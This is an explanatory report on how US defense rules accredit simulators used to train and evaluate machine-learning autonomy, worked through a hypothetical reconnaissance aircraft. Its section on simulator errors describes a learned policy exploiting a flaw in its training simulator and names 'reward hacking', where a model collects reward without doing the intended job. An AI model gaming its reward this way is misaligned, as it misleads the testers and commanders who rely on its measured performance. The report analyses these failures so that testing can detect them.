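# Accrediting Simulations Used to Train or Test Machine-Learning Military Autonomy

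## What accreditation certifies, and why a learning system changes the problem

Accreditation officially certifies that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. Armed forces use simulations to answer questions about their equipment that they can't answer in the field. By accrediting a simulation, a named organisation takes responsibility for relying on its results. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets the procedure for simulations in US operational testing, which means testing a system in the conditions it will meet in service. According to the manual, testers usually simulate because they have no real enemy equipment to fly against, the scenario is too large or dangerous to stage, or friendly forces are busy elsewhere.

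Machine learning makes certification harder. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, while an ordinary program follows rules that an engineer wrote. If the examples or trials come from a simulation, a fault in the simulation can cause a fault in the system's behaviour.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), which took effect on 17 September 2024. The department now calls itself the Department of War, and its official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the instruction unamended in September 2026.

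Verification determines whether a simulation and its data "accurately represent the developer's conceptual description and specifications". Validation determines how accurately they represent the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the "official certification" that the simulation "is acceptable for use for a specific purpose".

A very small simulator, with invented numbers, shows how these differ. Suppose a program predicts how far a truck travels before it stops. Its specification is one formula, the speed squared divided by twice the product of tyre friction and gravity, with friction fixed at 0.7. For a truck at 20 metres per second, the formula gives about 29 metres. Verification means checking that the program prints 29. If the programmer forgot to convert from kilometres per hour, it will print 377, and a hand calculation will catch the mistake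 without a truck test.

Validation requires comparing the program's predictions with the performance of a real truck. The real truck stops in 31 metres on a dry track and 51 metres on a wet one. The program doesn't model wet roads, so it predicts 29 metres in both cases, which is 2 metres too short on the dry track and 22 metres too short on the wet one. It is still fully verified, because the specification doesn't cover rain.

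Whether the program is good enough depends on its intended use. An official laying out parking lanes in a dry depot, with 5 metres to spare, can reasonably accredit it for that job but should refuse to accredit it for setting winter speed limits. The code is the same in both cases, so describing a simulator as "accredited" is incomplete without stating what it is accredited for.

The instruction therefore emphasizes the specific intended use, a detailed statement that must cover the class of problems the user wants to address (a decision to field a system, for instance), how the user will apply the simulation, and what kind of outputs it will produce. The accreditation criteria are the standards that the simulation must meet for that use. In the depot, the criterion is an error under 5 metres on dry ground. The Department of Defense also wants the effort balanced against the importance and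 risk of the decision, so a simulation with known errors can be accredited, provided the record lists its limitations and somebody has judged that they don't matter for the intended use.

### Who does what

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testing gives most of the work to the simulation's manager, who is responsible for developing the tool, verifying and validating it, and controlling its versions. The office that builds a simulator therefore also gathers the evidence that it is valid. The manual does not provide for a separate validation team. The closest equivalent is a modelling and simulation working group, which the programme manager (the official who runs the purchase) sets up under a subject expert. The group coordinates the work and identifies the live data needed, meaning measurements from real systems in real conditions.

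Some parts of a simulation have their own validation authority, an organisation that decides whether the representation is accurate enough for its use. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how simulations represent foreign forces, so a contractor can't decide by itself whether its model of another country's radar is accurate enough. Each military department has the final say on how widely shared models represent its own forces.

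The accreditation authority is the organisation or person that approves the simulation's use. For operational testing, this is the operational test agency, the independent military organisation that runs the tests. At the start, it writes an accreditation plan with its criteria, including how much uncertainty in the results it will accept. These criteria inform the manager's plan for verification and validation. The agency may not accredit the simulation for any part of the operating range until the manager has finished verification and validation for that part.

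Under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on operational testing, chooses which programmes go on an oversight list, and reports on them independently. For a programme on the list, the Director approves the simulation strategy, reviews the validation plan (which must arrive at least 30 days before the event it supports) and analyses the results separately. The test agency, rather than the Director, accredits the simulation, and must do so before the runs for record (those whose results go into the official evaluation) unless the Director grants a waiver.

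How thorough this checking is depends on the staff available to do it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), Congress's auditor, found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of the Director's oversight, and that a stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), an article on those findings, reports that because of the cuts, weapon systems reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Where the Director reviews a simulation less thoroughly, the test agency becomes the main outside check on the manager.

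### An aircraft that learns in a simulator

The example here is a hypothetical uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, and all the numbers given for it are invented. It carries a camera and no weapons, and its job is to fly out, photograph vehicles on the ground, stay clear of air-defence radar and return. Two of its components are learned. A manoeuvre policy takes in speed, position, fuel and radar warnings and outputs steering and throttle commands ten times a second. A detector takes in camera images and outputs boxes around the vehicles in them. A contractor built both components and the simulator, which has a flight model, a wind model, a set of simulated radars and a renderer that produces simulated camera images.

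The contractor uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule that gives an action for any situation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a technique for cases where a model must make a sequence of choices in a changing environment to reach a goal. No one can mark each choice as right or wrong when the model makes it, because that depends on how the whole task goes.

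At the start of each simulated flight, the simulator sets up the aircraft, the target, the radars and the wind. It computes what the aircraft's instruments would read, and the policy turns those readings into a command. The simulator then advances its physics by a tenth of a second, computes new readings, and updates a running score called the reward, which gains one point for each second the target is in view and loses five for each second inside radar coverage and a hundred for a crash. A twenty-minute flight involves 12,000 decisions. After the flight, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's numerical parameters so that commands that led to high totals become more likely and others less likely, and the next flight begins.

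Training takes place in a simulator partly because the early flights are nearly random and nearly all of them crash. The other reason is time, since half a million twenty-minute flights would take about 19 years of continuous flying and the contractor wants a policy by spring. Engineers never specify a turn at any stage, and everything the policy learns about wind, hills and radar comes from what the simulator computes.

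The detector instead uses supervised learning, in which the algorithm compares the model's output with a known correct answer and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. People have to draw the correct boxes on real photographs by hand, but the renderer can supply them for synthetic images because it placed the truck in the scene and has its exact position. The contractor can also render snow, dusk and vehicles that its own side has never photographed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, permits real data, synthetic data or both in the training set and in the independent test set. Testers keep the test set from the developers, and it may share no instance with the training data, but the same renderer could still have produced both sets.

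Suppose the renderer draws the edges of vehicles slightly too crisply. Crisp edges are then a strong sign of a truck in the synthetic images, so training strengthens the detector's response to them, but they disappear in real images taken through haze. The flaw may be too slight for a person to notice. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that very small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs in some machine-learning models, so an engineer's judgment that the renderer looks realistic is weak evidence that it is adequate for training.

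### Where the simulator's errors go

Suppose the contractor's wind model leaves out the violent turbulence that forms behind ridges. An engineer programming an ordinary autopilot sets a minimum clearance from terrain, say 200 metres, so the simulated aircraft never enters the air that the simulator models incorrectly, and the error has no effect.

The error starts to matter when a policy is trained in the same simulator. Hills hide the aircraft from radar, and because the simulator does not model turbulence, flying 20 metres from a ridge carries no penalty. Flights that stay close to ridges therefore earn more reward, and the algorithm makes them more frequent. By the end of training, the policy may spend much of each mission in the one region where the simulator is wrong and the real aircraft would probably not survive.

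A simulator's errors shape a learned system but do not change a conventional one. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems similarly distinguishes decision logic that people code by hand from logic that a system derives from its training data, though it leaves reinforcement learning out of its scope for now. When a policy is trained in simulation, the simulator produces that data.

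Let S(π) be the average score of a policy π in the simulator and R(π) the score it would get in real flight. The difference, G(π) = S(π) − R(π), is the sim-to-real gap in performance, though the term also covers differences in behaviour. Training searches for the policy with the highest S. Since S(π) = R(π) + G(π), training rewards a one-point increase in the gap as much as a one-point improvement in real flight.

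Suppose a cautious policy would score 70 in reality and 72 in the simulator, while a ridge-following policy would score 45 in reality and 80 in the simulator. Training produces the ridge-following policy because it scores higher in the simulator. An analyst who had measured the gap between simulated and real scores on the cautious policy would have found 2 points and reported an excellent simulator, but the gap for the ridge-following policy is 35 points. The gap depends on both the policy and the simulator, so a measurement made with one policy cannot be carried over to the next.

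Conventional systems can also absorb a simulator's errors, because engineers tune ordinary autopilots in simulators. The difference is one of degree, but it is very large. An engineer tries dozens of settings and knows that wind behaves oddly near hills, whereas the learning algorithm runs half a million flights with only the score to guide it. A policy stops changing once training ends, so testers can then treat it like any fixed system, provided they test it in real flight or in a simulator with different errors. If they test it in the simulator that trained it, the air over the ridges will be as calm as before and the policy will score 80 again.

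In a related failure, which the guidebook calls "reward hacking", a model collects reward without doing the job its designers intended. The Department of Defense considers detecting this a key function of developmental testing for reinforcement-learning models.

### The decisions that rest on the simulator

The aircraft's simulator feeds more decisions than the official evaluation.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the simulator supplies |
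| --- | --- | --- |
| Which trained version of the policy and detector to deliver | Contractor | Scores that rank the candidates |
| Whether a new policy may fly the real aircraft | Contractor and test range | A simulated crash rate |
| Where to spend 40 live test flights | Operational test agency | Conditions in which simulated performance drops |
| Whether the aircraft can work against dense air defences | Operational test agency | 5,000 runs for record |
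| Whether to buy and field it | Senior acquisition official | An evaluation that draws on those runs |
| Whether to release an updated policy | Programme manager | A comparison of old and new versions |

The problem in the third row is circular. A learned system can fail between the points of an ordinary test plan, so the guidebook recommends search methods in which each test's result sets the conditions of the next. It notes that the tools for this all rely on an accredited simulated test environment. Testers therefore need a trustworthy simulator to find where the policy fails, but the policy may fail exactly where the simulator is untrustworthy.

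The operational test agency accredits simulations that support operational testing, which covers the fourth row and, through it, the fifth. The aircraft acquires its ridge-following habit earlier, while the contractor is training and choosing among candidates. The general instruction may apply to that stage, since it covers simulations that the department's components use or have others use on their behalf, but the contractor's engineers decided that the wind model was good enough to train on.

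## What US defense rules and guidebooks require

Seven Department of Defense documents, issued between January 2023 and September 2025, bear on whether the contractor's engineers were free to decide on their own that the wind model was good enough to train on. Four are binding: a directive, an instruction and two manuals, which range from broad policy to procedure. The other three are guidebooks, which advise test teams but do not bind them. Together, the documents require somebody to accredit a simulator that trains a military system, but they don't specify who must do it or give a procedure for it.

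### Directive 3000.09: weapons only

Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) governs autonomous weapon systems. It requires that these weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by the Associated Press in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The directive does not govern the reconnaissance aircraft because it carries no weapon.

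Even for an armed aircraft, the testing procedures come from documents other than the directive. The Department of Defense cites the directive as part of the authority for Manual 5000.101, its 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, and requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies. The directive's effect on a simulator would depend on the simulator's intended use. If a programme offers simulated missions as evidence that an operator can stop an attack in time, the simulator has to represent the operator and the radio link credibly, as well as the aircraft.

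### Instruction 5000.61: any simulation that supports a defence product

Instruction 5000.61, which defines verification, validation and accreditation, has the widest scope of the binding documents. It applies to any simulation, and its associated data, that a Department of Defense component builds, uses, shares or manages, or that someone else handles on the component's behalf, if the simulation supports a defence process, product or procedure. These simulations need verification and validation throughout their lives, and accreditation for a specific intended use. A manoeuvre policy ordered by a military department is a defence product, so the instruction covers the simulator that trained it. It also covers the renderer's synthetic images, as associated data.

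There is little support in the text for a contractor who objects that a training simulator is an engineering tool, like a compiler, and that the government will test the finished policy anyway. The text has no exception for tools, and its examples of problems that an intended use might cover include trade-off studies, which engineers do while still designing a system.

The contractor has a better argument if it trained the policy with its own money before any contract existed. In that case, nobody ran the simulator on the department's behalf, so a military department that buys the finished policy could reasonably conclude that the instruction never applied to the simulator.

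Where the instruction does apply, it requires a record that identifies at least the version of the simulation, its intended use, the accreditation criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the results and limitations, and the person or organisation that made the decision. Such a record could have exposed the contractor's mistake, because an entry giving the use as "training low-level flight among hills" and the limitation as "no turbulence behind ridges" would alarm anyone who had to sign it. But the engineers could have listed that limitation only if they knew their wind model left out the turbulence.

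The instruction doesn't give the signer criteria for accrediting a simulation. It doesn't mention machine learning, and it leaves detailed practice to each military department. Operational test agencies are the accreditation authorities for operational testing, but the instruction doesn't name one for simulators used in training, so those have one only if the military department appoints it.

### The two manuals of December 2024

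The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation produced both manuals, and both took effect on 9 December 2024.

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning as the most mature area of AI. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", though the department promises to update the manual when test procedures for these mature. The manual therefore covers the reconnaissance aircraft's detector, which learned from labelled images, but not its manoeuvre policy, which learned by trial and error.

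The exclusion is defensible, since a binding procedure that no test team knows how to carry out would probably produce delay or empty paperwork. But it leaves out the component with the most opportunity to exploit the simulator, because the policy's actions determine which parts of the simulator it visits, while the detector receives only the images rendered for it. The whole aircraft must still go through operational testing under the general rules, so testers will examine the policy without procedures written for that kind of component.

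Even for the detector, the manual has stricter requirements for data than for the simulators that generate it. The programme must document how it prepared its datasets and what their limits are, and test plans must identify which data are real and which are synthetic. The independent test set must include examples unlike those in training. These rules don't require anyone to accredit the renderer that produced the training images. The manual does require accreditation for simulations that complement live data in the evaluation, which can include environments that combine real equipment with simulation and are shared by developers and testers. The test agency may therefore accredit an environment that a contractor also uses for training, but only for the agency's own use.

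Manual 5000.102 covers simulation directly and does not exclude reinforcement learning. The Department of Defense limits it to simulations that deliver or support "results for record in lieu of required live data" in operational testing and in live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and destroys targets. The 5,000 simulated missions against dense air defences fit that description, even though a reinforcement-learning policy flies them. Training flights do not, because they produce the aircraft's behaviour and no evaluator receives them as evidence of how it performs. If "support" included training, on the grounds that there would be no policy to evaluate without it, the manual would cover nearly every engineering tool in the programme.

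For the missions it covers, the manual requires a validation plan that names the outputs analysts will compare with live data, the conditions over which they will compare them, and any missing parameter, such as turbulence behind ridges, that may significantly influence the results. The plan must also justify the number of live trials. Analysts may not validate a simulation with the same data they used to fit it.

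Analysts must estimate both random and systematic uncertainty. Random error shrinks as runs accumulate, but systematic error, such as the error from the missing turbulence, does not. Running 50,000 missions instead of 5,000 would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

Where live data are missing for part of a simulation's operating range, the manual allows analysts to use sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see which ones affect the result), comparison with more detailed models, or expert review. They may also extrapolate from physical law if they quantify the uncertainty. In some instances, the absence of live data "may prevent the accreditation" of the simulation for that part of the range. The manual does not define those instances, so the operational test agency has to judge when this applies.

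All of this comes too late to improve the policy, because the contractor finishes training it long before the runs for record. Refusing accreditation would stop evaluators from relying on the simulated missions, but the aircraft would still fly too close to ridges.

### What the guidebooks add

The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems comes closest to addressing simulators used for training. In it, the Department of Defense advises that simulations will require verification, validation and accreditation if they create synthetic data, exercise a machine-learning model alone, or represent the whole system. This includes the renderer, whether its images are used for training or testing. The department expects the work to be lengthy, complex and expensive.

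- **Missing features.** The real environment has features that the simulator lacks and that nobody knows are missing. A machine-learning model may depend on details that a person would consider irrelevant, so a small omission can change its behaviour.
- **Timing.** Sensor readings and model outputs may arrive at slightly different moments in simulation and in reality. Suppose the invented simulator passes radar warnings to the policy instantly, while the real receiver takes 0.3 seconds. At 50 metres per second the aircraft flies 15 metres in that time, which matters a great deal 20 metres from a ridge.
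- **Scarce live data.** Live tests usually cover a small part of the conditions of interest, and they may leave out the dense air defences that made simulation necessary.
- **Randomness.** Sensors, actuators, computers and the learning algorithms themselves all vary in ways that are hard to reproduce.

According to the guidebook, statistical methods can help validate a simulation when live data, which are scarce, cover only part of its range. The guidebook warns that these methods cannot validate the simulation in regions that have no live data and where the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in conditions can produce a large change in the result.

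In a hypothetical example, testers fly the real aircraft 200, 150 and 100 metres from a ridge and find that the simulator overstates its score by 2, 3 and 4 points. A straight line through those errors predicts an error of between 5 and 6 points at 20 metres. If violent turbulence begins at 60 metres, the true error could be 35 points, and testers could not tell this from the three measurements. Manual 5000.102 is more permissive about extrapolation, allowing it when it is based on physical law. That may be reasonable for the air itself, where the physics is well known, but it is much less reasonable for the aircraft as a whole, because a learned policy's commands can change abruptly with its sensor readings and no physical law governs how.

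The guidebook offers a partial remedy from Koopman and Wagner (2018). Engineers build simulations at several levels of detail and use the more detailed ones to check the simplifications in the others. The contractor could compute the airflow behind one real hill in full detail and compare it with the training simulator's air in the same place. The full computation would be far too slow for training, but the comparison would reveal the calm air over the ridges without risking an aircraft.

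The guidebook covers reinforcement learning briefly and leaves a fuller discussion to later editions. It treats the reward function as the natural measure of a model's performance, on the grounds that any better measure would also make a better reward function. This works if the reward comes from real flights, but if the simulator computes the reward, the simulator's errors affect the measure too. A test team that followed this advice without validating the simulator would give the ridge-following policy the highest score.

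The Department of Defense also considers machine-learning models themselves subject to Instruction 5000.61, because they are models used in defense processes. It expects the military departments to define how to validate these models. No such procedure had been published as of February 2025.

In May 2025 the offices for developmental and operational testing jointly issued a more statistical guide, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025). It describes best practices but explicitly does not require them. It recommends a nine-step process that starts by stating the simulation's intended use, sets acceptance criteria before estimating how much data to collect, and ends by judging whether the simulation is acceptable for that use.

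The guidebook relies largely on hypothesis tests to compare simulated and live results. These tests start by assuming that the two agree and look for evidence that they don't. With few live flights, a test can easily miss a real error in the simulator, which leaves that assumption in place. Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of missions will succeed when the true figure is 70%. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the error about one time in six with 5 live flights, and about 19 times in 20 with 40. A report that testers "found no significant difference" therefore means little without the number of flights. The guidebook treats these tests as only an aid to the accreditation decision.

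Some of the service rules listed in the guidebook are old. The Army's pamphlet on verification, validation and accreditation dates from 1999 and its regulation on managing simulations from 2014, while the Air Force's instruction dates from 2020. The Army regulation lets an official accredit a simulation for a whole class of applications, and a new application within that class doesn't need a complete new validation. Someone might therefore assume that a flight simulator with class accreditation for training pilots can also be used to train a machine-learning policy. The Department of Defense requires separate accreditation for each specific use in testing, but the guidebook is about testing and does not settle the question for training. Its list of governing policy includes Manual 5000.102 but omits Manual 5000.101, which covers AI.

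The guidebook refers readers to guidelines that NATO's Science and Technology Organization published in 2021 on the risks of relying on a simulation. The NATO guidelines explain how to identify, analyse and reduce those risks, while most of the American guidebook covers designing experiments and comparing data. Both documents are advisory, but a programme could use the NATO guidelines to decide how much evidence a particular use of a simulation needs, and the American guidebook to collect it.

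The newest of the seven is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which also states that it is not a directive. It covers military systems that act independently in the physical world, whether their decision rules are learned or written by hand, so it applies to both halves of the aircraft. It recommends extensive use of simulation, and its methods for planning tests include domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's parameters so that a system does not come to depend on any one setting. It also warns that the performance of opaque components is unknown in untested scenarios. This limits the advice on simulation, because a simulated scenario counts as tested only if the simulator represents it accurately.

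The September guidebook's policy chapter still has a section on Instruction 5000.89, the general testing instruction of 2020. Instruction 5000.98 has superseded that instruction's parts on operational testing. In May 2025 the department was still drafting a separate instruction for developmental testing, the stage that matters most here because the contractor trains and selects its machine-learning policies during development.

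### Which rule covers which use

A simulator can need accreditation for one use but not for another. The table shows how the binding documents apply to the aircraft, assuming that a military department ordered both learned components.

| Use of the simulator | Instruction 5000.61 | Manual 5000.101 | Manual 5000.102 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the manoeuvre policy | Applies | Excludes reinforcement learning | Does not apply |
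| Rendering training images for the detector | Applies | Requires documentation of the dataset | Does not apply |
| Rendering images for the independent test set | Applies | Applies | Applies if the images replace required live data |
| Flying the 5,000 runs for record | Applies | Applies to the detector only | Applies |

The rules cover training the manoeuvre policy least, since only the general instruction clearly applies to it. The February guidebook's advice on synthetic data might also apply, depending on what counts as synthetic data. The simulated readings that a policy learns from are training data in the ordinary sense, and all four difficulties the guidebook describes affect them. A contractor could still argue that the advice covers datasets that are generated and stored, such as rendered images, and not a stream of readings inside a training run. That argument is weak, but the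 guidebook can't overrule it because it isn't binding.

A programme manager doesn't need a new rule to close this gap. Instruction 5000.61 provides grounds for asking the military department to appoint an accreditation authority for the training simulator, and the validation plan contents that Manual 5000.102 prescribes would serve as a template.

### Cuts at the test office and changes in 2026

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also approves any exceptions to the two manuals for programmes on the oversight list, so the staff cuts since May 2025, which have limited the director's oversight, directly affect simulators. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has also stopped issuing public reports on weapons testing. The Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money, while critics expect costly mistakes.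 Without the reports, people outside the department have one less way to learn whether simulated results held up.

The cuts probably also affect the missing rules. The Director's office originated Manual 5000.101, so its reduced staff would presumably have to write the promised update on reinforcement learning.

The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is also due to change. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered an update to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities (Associated Press). A programme that has derived accreditation criteria for an armed aircraft from the current version should expect to revisit them. The memorandum also makes assurance one of four pillars of national security policy on AI, and defines it as keeping AI systems reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and safe from interference (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). An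 accreditor would have to define each of these qualities in terms a simulator can measure.

Another initiative, Project Agincourt, could shift the balance between simulated and live evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set it up to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the department expands. This should produce more live data, and Manual 5000.102 already accepts combat data for validating simulations, but those data arrive only after units have the system. The manual applies to every standard acquisition pathway, so buying faster does not in itself exempt a programme from accreditation. The project also connects robotics companies directly with military units, and some of those companies may bring policies that they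 trained earlier, at their own expense, in simulators the department has never seen.

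## Stating the intended use: training, evaluation or both

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 defines a simulation's intended use by the problem, the way the user applies the simulation and the kind of outputs it produces. Training and evaluation differ on all three. For example, a training simulator produces a policy, while an evaluation simulator produces an estimate of how well a policy performs, and an official's decision to buy or reject an aircraft is partly based on that estimate. A company with a finished policy will probably argue that the simulator behind it no longer matters because the government can test the policy itself. Whether that argument works depends on the simulator's intended use.

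### What an error costs

If the training simulator omits the turbulence behind ridges but the test simulator models it, the contractor gets a policy that flies too close to hills. The test agency can still find the problem by flying the policy in the test simulator or watching the real aircraft near a hill. The contractor then corrects the wind model and retrains, losing a few weeks.

If the evaluation simulator lacks the turbulence, the error directly distorts the test result. The agency reports a high success rate from its 5,000 runs for record, an official relies on that rate to buy the aircraft, and the unit flying it discovers the mistake. If the evaluation simulator instead makes the turbulence twice as violent as it really is, a sound aircraft scores poorly and the department may cancel it. The same exaggeration in training produces a policy that keeps further from hills than it needs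 to, which the programme can often tolerate.

So errors in a training simulation do less harm, but only if the later tests are good enough to find them. If the policy would lose the aircraft on one mission in 20, the chance that 40 live flights all end safely is about 13%, so testers would probably see the problem. If it would lose the aircraft on one mission in 100, that chance is about 67%. Both figures assume that the test flights meet the same conditions as real missions. The ridge-following policy could fly 400 times over a flat test range without trouble.

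### Whether a training simulator needs accreditation

The case against accrediting training simulators is that accreditation exists to let people rely on a simulation's results, and nobody needs to rely on the results of a training simulator. Once training ends, the reward totals are no longer needed, and testers can examine the trained policy directly because it is a fixed function. A simulator's accuracy is also a poor guide to the policy's quality, since a badly designed reward produces a bad policy even in an excellent simulator, and a crude simulator can train a good policy. Accreditation would be a nuisance too, because engineers may change a training simulator several times a week and the instruction ties each accreditation record to an identified version. On this view, the programme should spend the money on testing the policy.

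The case for accreditation is that testers only sample a policy's behaviour, while training shapes all of it. For example, testers may never try a radar warning over a snowy valley with a failing airspeed sensor, and the aircraft's reaction to that combination comes entirely from the simulator. With an ordinary autopilot, they could read the rule and work out what it would do. A learned policy has no readable rule and may respond quite differently to two similar situations, so good behaviour in the tested situations is weak evidence about the situations between them.

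The later tests can also miss problems. Turbulence near the ground is hard to model, so the evaluation simulator may well lack it too. The test agency uses simulated results to decide where to fly live tests, so those flights can miss the same problems.

The case for accreditation is stronger than the case against it when a system must work in conditions its testers can't reproduce, as the reconnaissance aircraft must. But the opponents are right that a training simulator doesn't have to predict anything accurately. The Department of Defense comes close to this view in its February 2025 guidebook. The guidebook advises test teams to check that simulated training data contain the key features of the environment in which the model will operate, and data can do that while getting many details wrong.

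### Crude simulators that train good policies

The opponents' best evidence comes from robots. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained simulated four-legged robots to walk to a goal through unfamiliar buildings using a depth camera. They used two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind computed the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The crude kind left out the legs and, once a second, moved the robot to where its commanded speed would have taken it, unless it would have hit something.

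The crude simulations produced better policies. For one robot, policies trained in the crude version of one simulator reached the goal 62% of the time when the researchers tested them with full leg physics, which had not been part of their training. Policies trained with leg physics reached it 24% of the time. The researchers then ran a real robot in an office lobby, 15 times for each type of policy. Policies from the crude simulation always reached the goal, while those from two detailed simulators reached it 40% and 67% of the time.

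Truong and colleagues give two reasons why policies trained in the crude simulation did better than those trained in the two detailed ones. The crude simulation ran so much faster that its policies got ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. The policies trained in the detailed simulators also learned the quirks of their simulated legs. For one robot, success fell from 50% to 22% when policies trained in one detailed simulator were run in the other.

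The experiment was small, covering five routes through one lobby, and the manufacturer's controller moved the real robot's legs. Truong and colleagues accept that learning to walk still requires a high-fidelity simulator. The aircraft's policy commands steering and throttle ten times a second, which is closer to walking than to finding a way across a lobby. The crude simulation also left out physics that the manufacturer's controller handled, but kept the walls, which the policy had to avoid. A flight simulator without turbulence would leave out a hazard that the ridge-following policy has to handle, and its only benefit would be faster training.

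The same experiment also shows the risk of using simulation for evaluation. In a simulated copy of the lobby, policies trained in one detailed simulator succeeded 60% of the time and policies trained in the other 20%. On the real robot, the first group succeeded 40% of the time and the second 67%, so anyone who had trusted the simulated scores would have picked the worse policies.

Later work mostly supports training in crude simulators, with caveats. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) gives a formal account of training in simulators that leave out part of the real system's state, and lists several earlier navigation experiments in which such training worked at least as well as training in detailed simulators. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that mixed real demonstrations with simulated data, some of it from scenes that resembled the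 real task without copying it. Average success on six real tasks, with a robot arm and a humanoid, rose from 45% to 83%. The survey also warns that success under calibrated conditions doesn't guarantee transfer to untested environments, and concludes that researchers have to test transfer directly.

For two-legged walking robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) recommends first calibrating the simulator against the real machine to make it more faithful, and only then training the policy to tolerate the remaining errors. This fits the exception that Truong and colleagues made for walking, where the policy controls the physics directly and the simulated physics therefore has to be roughly right.

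### DARPA's bet on imprecise simulators

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying the crude approach on a larger scale in its TIAMAT programme. DARPA (2023) hypothesised that a policy trained across many low-fidelity simulators could transfer to the real world within a day, instead of weeks or months.

*From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasoning for training a policy mostly in many crude simulations. The Air Force plans missions on a 24-hour cycle, and training in a detailed simulator takes far too long for that. A policy can also overfit to one simulator's physics. Different places share a structure; for example, all doors let people through, however they look. A policy trained in many crude simulations should learn that structure because little else stays the same between them. The plan still includes a limited amount of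 high-fidelity simulation.

Fourteen teams are taking part in DARPA's programme *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*. In the first phase, they work with simple simulators, then get one hour to explore unfamiliar simulated places before the organisers score them. In the second phase, they get eight hours of practice with a real four-legged robot on the actual terrain, and the organisers measure how far the robot's performance differs from its performance in simulation. Each phase lasts 18 months, according to the programme's page.

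Neither the page nor the paper reports any results, so TIAMAT isn't yet evidence that the theory is true. The paper's provisional metrics cover speed and whether the robot finds the right objects in the right places, but not how often the robot damages itself, which is the first thing an accreditor would ask about an aircraft. But if the theory is true, a rule requiring training simulators to be accurate would forbid a method the department paid to develop.

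### How domain randomisation works

Domain randomisation deliberately varies a simulator's behaviour between runs. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey, calls it the most common method for sim-to-real transfer. The engineer chooses settings that might differ in reality, such as wind strength, engine thrust, sensor delay or image brightness, and gives each a range. The simulator draws new values from those ranges at the start of every simulated flight. The policy isn't given the values, so training favours behaviour that works across all the ranges.

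Ordinary training looks for the policy that scores highest under one fixed group of simulator settings, while randomised training looks for the policy with the highest average score over settings drawn from the simulator's distribution.

In calm air, the invented aircraft scores 80 with the ridge-following policy and 72 with the cautious one, so ordinary training picks the ridge follower. If the engineers add turbulence behind ridges in half the flights, the ridge follower scores 45 in those flights and averages 62.5 overall. The cautious policy stays away from ridges and still scores 72, so training picks it instead. If the turbulence appears in only a fifth of the flights, the ridge follower averages 73 and training picks it again.

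Domain randomisation depends on the range chosen for each parameter and how often each value comes up. It can vary only what the simulator includes, so randomising the strength of a steady wind does nothing about turbulence that the wind model can't produce. Engineers can partly compensate by pushing the simulated aircraft at random moments, to stand in for forces they haven't thought of. Noorani and colleagues object that domain randomisation, like its usual alternatives, assumes a small gap between simulation and reality, and that even the best simulators don't satisfy this assumption.

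In automatic domain randomisation, as *Physical AI* describes it, an algorithm starts from calibrated real values and widens or narrows each parameter's range according to how well the policy performs at the edges of that range.

### Why a randomised simulator makes a poor evaluator

An evaluator wants to know how often the aircraft will fail in service, so simulated conditions must occur about as often as they do in reality. Engineers choose training ranges for a different purpose, to make the policy robust. If the finished policy crashes on 6% of turbulent flights and 0.5% of calm ones, it will crash on about 3.3% of flights in a simulator where half are turbulent. If only one real mission in ten is turbulent, the true rate is about 1.1%, a third of the simulated figure. Ranges milder than reality would instead make the simulated crash rate too low.

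Automatic randomisation is worse for evaluation. The algorithm gives a strong policy harder conditions than a weak one, so their scores can't be compared directly.

In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense nevertheless recommends automatic domain randomisation for testing, to generate difficult scenarios that a human planner would miss. It cautions that biased randomisation may skew the results and that choosing realistic ranges takes expertise. Randomisation is a sound way to find failures, but the average score it produces doesn't measure performance. An evaluator who knows how often each condition occurs in service can correct the average, for example by weighting the turbulent flights as one in ten instead of one in two. This works only if the simulator recorded its settings for each flight and represented each condition accurately.

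### Why one simulator shouldn't do both jobs

Instruction 5000.61 does not prohibit accrediting one simulator for both training and evaluation. But errors in a training simulator are tolerable only because a later test with different errors can expose their effects. If an official accredits the same simulator for both uses, its errors affect what the policy learns and then hide the resulting faults during evaluation.

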